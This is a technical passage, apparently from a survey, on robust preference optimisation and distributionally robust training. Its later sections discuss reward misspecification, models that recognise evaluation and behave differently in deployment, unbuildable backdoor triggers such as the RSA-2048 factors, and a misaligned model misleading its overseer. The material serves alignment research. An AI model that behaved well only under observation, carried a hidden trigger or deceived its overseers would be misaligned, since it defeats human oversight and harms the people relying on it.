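Robust DPO gave larger improvements. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. On the HHH-Alignment comparisons, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at ρ = 0.8 but fell to 64.5% at ρ = 1. Accuracy on data like the training data also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5%. Robust training usually reduces performance on such data, so the gain may come partly from some other effect of the reweighting. These figures are averages over test sets, and the best ρ differed between test sets.

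### When the reward model is wrong

Robust policy training gives more weight to prompts whose answers the reward model scores low. An unusual prompt can therefore seem to need no further training because the reward model overrates bad answers to it. If the reward model instead underrates good answers, the prompt gains weight and the policy learns to avoid those answers. Training the reward model robustly first may reduce such errors, but this training only reweights comparisons already in the data.

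Even a perfect fit to the comparisons doesn't determine which prompt has the lowest reward. Rewards of 2 and 1 for two answers predict that 73% of people prefer the first, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change any prediction. But the robust policy objective compares rewards between prompts, so these arbitrary constants can affect the weights. Subtracting the reference model's mean reward on the same prompt would remove them. Robust DPO doesn't have this problem because its loss depends only on differences between answers.

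### Balancing skills against specialists

Losses on preference datasets for different skills are also hard to compare, because a high loss can mean that the model needs more training or that the annotators disagreed. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) address this by first training a specialist model on each dataset with DPO. They then train one general model and measure how far its loss on each example exceeds the specialist's, counting negative differences as zero. The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the datasets, and training minimises the highest mean excess loss on any of them.

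Once the general model matches a specialist on every example in a dataset, that dataset stops contributing to training. Comparisons that neither model could learn also contribute little. However, if a specialist has memorised its training data, the target it provides may not reflect real skill. Training the specialists doubles the number of updates, however many datasets there are.

The largest experiment combined helpfulness, coding and harmlessness in a model with 7 billion parameters. The second column below is the mean score on five benchmarks. The third, calculated from the published scores, is the largest amount by which any benchmark score fell below that of the specialist in that skill.

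| Method | Mean score | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO on the combined data | 51.0 | 4.8 |
| DPO with equal sampling of datasets | 45.0 | 24.5 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 51.5 | 3.8 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 54.4 | 4.1 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 53.2 | 3.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.42 is the difference in mean score between reweighting and equal sampling, while the gain over standard DPO is 3.43 points. The largest shortfall shrank by at most about one point, and averaging the specialists' parameters did almost as well on this measure. AutoMixAlign therefore improved the average more clearly than the worst case, although its objective measures preference loss, not benchmark scores.

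Neither version was better in every case, but resampling had a clear advantage when many of the datasets were small. Corrado and colleagues combined a safety dataset of 10,000 examples with ten copies of a 250-example coding dataset, counting them as 11 tasks. In one pass, equal sampling with reweighting used only about 1,136 safety examples, and at most 90% of the model's answers were non-toxic. Resampling used more safety data, and almost 100% of the answers were non-toxic.

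### Groups of people who disagree

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied worst-group training to groups of people with different preferences. (Their method is also abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method.) The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the groups' comparisons, and training minimises the preference loss of the worst group. The prompt includes a description or number for the group, so the model can learn a different answer for each one.

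Without this label, worst-group training can prevent the model from learning anything from a disagreement. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to B and the other 10% prefer B. DPO training on the average loss settles on a margin that predicts the 90% share, with a loss of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. The lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.69, at a margin of zero, where the model has the same relative preference for A and B as the reference model. With the label, both losses can be close to zero.

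Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. On average over five runs, robust training lowered the worst country's loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They present these results in graphs without exact figures. The two countries that robust training gave more weight were already the worst before preference training. Robust training offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

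In the survey experiment, each country's most popular answer counted as the preferred one. Training for the country where the model did worst therefore didn't protect people who disagreed with the majority in their own country.

Recent studies show that preference training that optimises average performance can serve groups unequally. In *MixDPO* (2026), education groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins than the overall average after DPO. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models chose a group's most common answer. DPO raised this rate for every group but widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, even though training used the same questions for each group compared.

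Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend the group method with three separate uncertainty sets. The first limits how far group shares can move from those in the training data. The second allows small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, which covers prompts near those in the data. The third allows the adversary to reverse a share $s$ of the preference labels. For a positive margin, reversing the label adds exactly $m$ to the DPO loss, so the worst-case loss is

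$$\log(1+e^{-m})+s\,m .$$

For $s$ below one half, this is lowest when $\sigma(m)=1-s$. With $s=0.1$, training stops increasing the model's confidence in a preference once it reaches 90%, which limits the damage from a wrong label or a real disagreement.

Jian and Yang report that TPO matched or outperformed DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift. Their theorem, which covers a simplified class of models, bounds the error in the learned parameters by a quantity proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

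Group methods also need to know who made each comparison. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this information is often missing, and finding the single policy with the highest average reward across types of people may also require it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead infers the distribution of preferences from unlabelled comparisons and trains a policy to reflect it proportionally. In the example above, such a policy would favour A about nine times in ten. The minority would influence the answers in proportion to its size, whereas worst-group training gives it as much influence as the majority.

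## Tasks and failures that training cannot present

Robust training gives more weight to training tasks on which the agent scores badly, whether those tasks involve robots, mazes or preference groups. Even with better optimisation, it can therefore miss failures on tasks that training never produces, failures that earn a good score, and failures that appear only after training ends.

### Tasks outside the support

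The support of a distribution is the set of tasks it can produce at all. CVaR considers every mixture $q$ with $q(\tau)\le p(\tau)/\alpha$, so a task with $p(\tau)=0$ also has $q(\tau)=0$, however small α is. A ball based on $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ has the same limit, because the divergence is infinite as soon as $q$ gives any probability to a task that $p$ cannot produce. Even min-max training finds only the worst task within the support. (A one-in-a-million task is inside the support, although a finite sample will probably miss it.)

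Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a share $b$ of the tasks in use is new. If the other tasks respect the density-ratio limit, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ \le\ (1-b)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+b .$$

If the CVaR is at most 0.29, as in the earlier example, and one task in ten is new, the bound is 0.36. The last term assumes that the agent fails completely on every new task, because the training losses give no information about those tasks. If losses have no upper limit, there is no bound.

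The divergences also treat a harmless change as infinitely large. Consider a robot trained with loads of exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg that has to carry 2.5 kg in use. No reweighting of the training tasks produces this load, although the robot would probably manage it. The Wasserstein distance handles this case better. It pairs tasks from $p$ with tasks from $q$ so that the average distance within pairs, $W(p,q)$, is as small as possible. Here every pair is at least half a kilogram apart, and a robot trained mostly on neighbouring loads would be close to the new task. If the task loss changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance, then

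$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_p[L]+s\,W(p,q).$$

If the mean training loss is 0.10 and the loss changes by at most 0.04 per kilogram, every mixture within an average of 2 kg of the training mixture has a mean loss of at most 0.18.

This bound depends on the slope limit holding well beyond the training range. An average change of 2 kg allows the adversary to leave 90% of tasks unchanged and add 20 kg to the rest. If the gripper gives way at 12 kg, the loss jumps and the figure of 0.04 is wrong. The designers also need a measure of the difference between tasks, and weight in kilograms cannot measure the difference between carrying a box and opening a door.

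Wasserstein sets are also hard to optimise over. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) note that exact reformulations usually require convexity, which deep networks lack, while common approximations admit implausible distributions and make the solution too cautious. Their method, GAS-DRO, instead searches over the parameters of a generative model. In the main version this is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The adversary adjusts the generator to produce data that gives the predictor a high loss, and a rising penalty applies if the generator becomes too poor at reconstructing the original data. The predictor then trains on the generated data, and the cycle repeats.

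Limiting the reconstruction loss also limits $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$, apart from terms that the adversary cannot change. AR-MAML and DiAMetR use the same order of arguments, which lets $q$ produce new tasks as long as it still produces the old ones. But the divergence does not require the new tasks to resemble the old ones. If the adversary keeps $p$ with probability $1-u$ and spends the remaining $u$ on tasks outside the support, then

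$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\log\frac{1}{1-u}.$$

A limit of 0.05 allows $u$ to be 4.9%, whether the new tasks are slightly heavier loads or nonsense. The realism of the generated data therefore depends on the generator, and on the assumption that small changes to its parameters give plausible variations of what it learned. Wen and Yang's analysis also assumes that the generator can come within a Wasserstein distance Γ of every distribution that might occur in use. Any remaining mismatch adds an error of up to Γ times the slope of the loss, so the analysis again depends on the assumption about that slope.

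They tested the method on forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity. The training data came from California in 2023–2024, and the 14 test sets came from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | Average over test sets | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein set, approximate | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
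| KL set | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Generated data, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Generator inside a KL set | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein set on a generator's internal representation | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Generated data without an adversary gave about three-fifths of GAS-DRO's improvement on average, but only a quarter of it on the worst test set. The adversary therefore seems to matter most where the error is highest. The KL set also helped, although it has no guarantee for data outside its support. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict difficulty, since Queensland's 2021 data were the farthest away, yet every method did worse on Queensland's 2023 data.

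These were single forecasts, and a task generator for an agent would also have to produce workable dynamics and rewards. A simpler response is to widen the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers can already train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators, generative models of environments or learned world models. This expands the support, but designers still have to think of the kinds of task that lie outside it.

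### Failures that score as successes

Suppose a courier robot earns reward for completed deliveries. In 1% of its tasks a person is blocking the corridor, and the robot should stop. The reward function's designers did not think of this case, so the function counts stopping as a failed delivery and pushing past the person as a success. Policy S stops, while policy P pushes past and is also slightly worse at ordinary deliveries.

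| | Loss on ordinary tasks | Scored loss, corridor blocked | True loss, corridor blocked | Mean scored loss | Scored CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy S | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.145 |
| Policy P | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

Average training selects S, because the wrong scores affect too few tasks to change the choice. CVaR with any α below 0.19 and min-max training both select P. In min-max training, the adversary keeps raising the weight of the blocked corridors until the robot learns to push past people. The scored loss on those tasks is then zero, so the adversary lowers their weight, and the scores provide no signal to raise it again.

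Measuring regret does not help here, because pushing past achieves the best possible score in a blocked corridor. Discarding the worst 1% of tasks before taking the tail would restore policy S, but it would also discard an equally rare catastrophe that scores badly.

Wrong rewards are also most likely to go unnoticed in rare tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there and reward behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty. For the courier, this could mean waiting when an unexpected person is in the corridor, even though the existing reward favours continuing.

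### Telling training from use

An agent's observations may show whether it is in training. A date later than anything in its training data may suggest real use, while a simulated customer who behaves too predictably may suggest training. Suppose an agent has a loss of 0 when it sees signs of training and 1 when it sees signs of real use. Every mixture of training tasks then gives a loss of 0, so the average, CVaR and min-max objectives all reach their minimum of 0, even though the loss after deployment is 1.

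Formally, this is another case of the support limit, because the version of the job with a sign of real use is a task that training never produced. It also breaks the slope assumption behind the Wasserstein bound, because the agent's own behaviour makes the loss jump from 0 to 1 between two versions that may differ in only one small detail.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report for OpenAI that models often say they are being evaluated, guess the purpose of the test and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Unexpectedly, all six models had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated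 purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. Recognising a test therefore doesn't imply that a model is hiding bad behaviour, but a test score may partly reflect what the model believes the test is for, which makes it a less reliable estimate of the loss in production.

If an agent could not tell the difference, ordinary statistics would give some protection even against deliberate failures. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that behaves unacceptably with the same unknown probability at every step. If all probabilities seem equally plausible at first, and the model behaves acceptably for $n$ training steps, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is

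$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of a failure in 10,000 steps of use is about 1%. If the model chose its failure rate to maximise its chance of getting through training and then failing in use, it would get through training about 37% of the time, and its chance of failing in use would still be about 1%. Both calculations assume that the model cannot tell training from use. A model that can tell them apart can have a failure rate of zero in training and any rate in use.

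### Rare catastrophes and triggers nobody can build

Average loss is a reasonable summary of performance when mistakes are small and operators can correct them. It is less suitable for a powerful system that could cause irreversible harm in a single task. If an agent does something catastrophic in one task in a million, and each catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, these failures add only 0.000001 to its mean loss, but the expected number of catastrophes over ten million tasks in deployment is ten.

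Hubinger builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that an agent should earn a high average reward and always behave acceptably. The standard for acceptable behaviour is deliberately low, so an agent can meet it even if it makes an honest mistake or achieves nothing useful. This reflects Christiano's distinction between benign failures, which come from incompetence, and malign failures, which come from wrong goals. Minimising the worst task loss would instead spend much of the training on tasks the agent fails harmlessly. Hubinger argues that adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the ordinary loss would not be enough, because it gives only an average guarantee for the training distribution.

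The next step is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and the model is penalised for each one. The search can never be exhaustive. If each further kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the last, a thousand times as much searching finds only about ten more kinds. A more basic difficulty is that the adversary may know exactly what triggers a failure and still be unable to produce the trigger.

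Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public code-breaking challenge that nobody could factor at the time. The adversary therefore cannot build the triggering input, but if someone published the factors years later, the model could recognise them with a single multiplication. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular trigger. Hubinger's more practical example is a model that reads the date, and any condition that is easier to check than to create would have the same effect.

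### Searching over descriptions

Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is valid, but Christiano's original rules exclude "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" because no model could avoid failing on it. The model must realistically be able to behave acceptably on every allowed description, and the descriptions must make failures easy for the adversary to find.

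Hubinger replaces this strict rule with probabilities. Let $U$ stand for unacceptable behaviour in use and $D$ for a description. For every description,

$$P(U)\ \ge\ P(D)\,P(U\mid D).$$

An overseer estimates both probabilities on the right-hand side, the adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training penalises the model by that product. Suppose the overseer expects one input in a thousand to contain the factors and, after examining the model, estimates a 90% chance that it would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.0009, and calculating it doesn't require factoring the number. An absurd description adds little penalty because its probability is close to zero.

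The description "any input" gives exactly $P(U)$, so an overseer with perfect judgement would not need an adversary. A real overseer asked only how likely the model is to misbehave could easily overlook the trigger, but might judge the risk well once the adversary has mentioned factorisations. Hubinger similarly argues for keeping the adversary because it adds information to the process and can be trained for its own task. Descriptions can therefore extend the search beyond the support of the training tasks, but the estimate then depends on an overseer's judgement, whereas CVaR uses measured losses.

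This judgement is hard to make reliable because Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the model, for example a person who can consult it, so a misaligned model could mislead its own overseer. One remedy is to use an earlier version that the designers still trust. That version could search the saved versions for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and training would restart from just before that point. If the behaviour persists once it appears, a binary search through 1,000 saved versions takes about ten checks.

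The overseer also has to understand how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can give it. An overseer that is suspicious by default will penalise dangerous opaque models, but it will penalise safe ones too. Some capable model must therefore be transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is acceptable, and training must be able to find that model. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and sees little chance for the approach without such transparency. The penalty creates a further problem because it decreases not only when the model stops misbehaving but also when the overseer stops noticing the misbehaviour.

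Transparency could also help more modestly, by letting designers read what a model believes about the differences between training and use. They could then deploy it only where it cannot tell the two apart. The statistical argument above would apply there, although it limits only the probability of failure and requires far more steps in training than in use.

Later work has tested parts of this argument. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes an experiment with a text generator in which injuries stood in for catastrophes. The researchers left the generator unchanged and used adversarial training on a classifier that rejected text introducing an injury. The system draws samples from the generator until the classifier accepts one. This protects only against generator failures that the classifier recognises. A search over concrete inputs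 also cannot cover triggers that nobody can build.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues against relying on more capable systems to become robust without special effort, because even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Worst-case robustness may therefore keep lagging behind average ability. Systems built for a single game are limited evidence about today's general models, but they show that very strong average performance can coexist with serious weaknesses.

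Hubinger later worked on deliberately misaligned models. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes them as a way to study how misalignment arises and whether training can remove it. When researchers know what triggers the misaligned behaviour, they can test a proposed remedy by checking the model with and without the trigger, but this does not reveal an unknown trigger in another model.

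### Asking for help

When training can include none of the tasks that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, an agent may still be able to ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this option, citing work by Trinh and co-authors on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and decide whether to ask an expert for the best action, with a penalty for asking.

Suppose 1% of tasks in use are new, and the agent has a loss of 1 on them, compared with 0.05 on familiar tasks. Asking an expert solves the task but incurs a loss of 0.2. The agent recognises 90% of new tasks as unfamiliar, but asks unnecessarily on 5% of familiar ones.

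| | Mean loss on new tasks | Mean loss on familiar tasks | Overall mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.0595 |
| Asks when a task seems unfamiliar | 0.28 | 0.058 | 0.0597 |

Asking the expert reduces the loss on new tasks by almost three quarters but leaves the overall mean practically unchanged. Optimising the mean would therefore not favour asking, even if new tasks could be included in it. However, about 85% of the questions concern familiar tasks, so the expert has to answer six to seven questions for each one that was needed. In fast-moving situations such as driving, there may be no time to ask.

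An expert can also correct a wrong reward, but only if the agent asks. The courier robot met blocked corridors in 1% of its training tasks, so they would not seem unfamiliar, and it would push past without asking. An agent that deliberately behaves differently in use than in training would have no reason to ask either, which favours a separate detector that the agent does not control. That detector would still need testing on new kinds of task. The example assumes a 90% detection rate, but designers can measure this rate only on the unfamiliar tasks they have thought to create.
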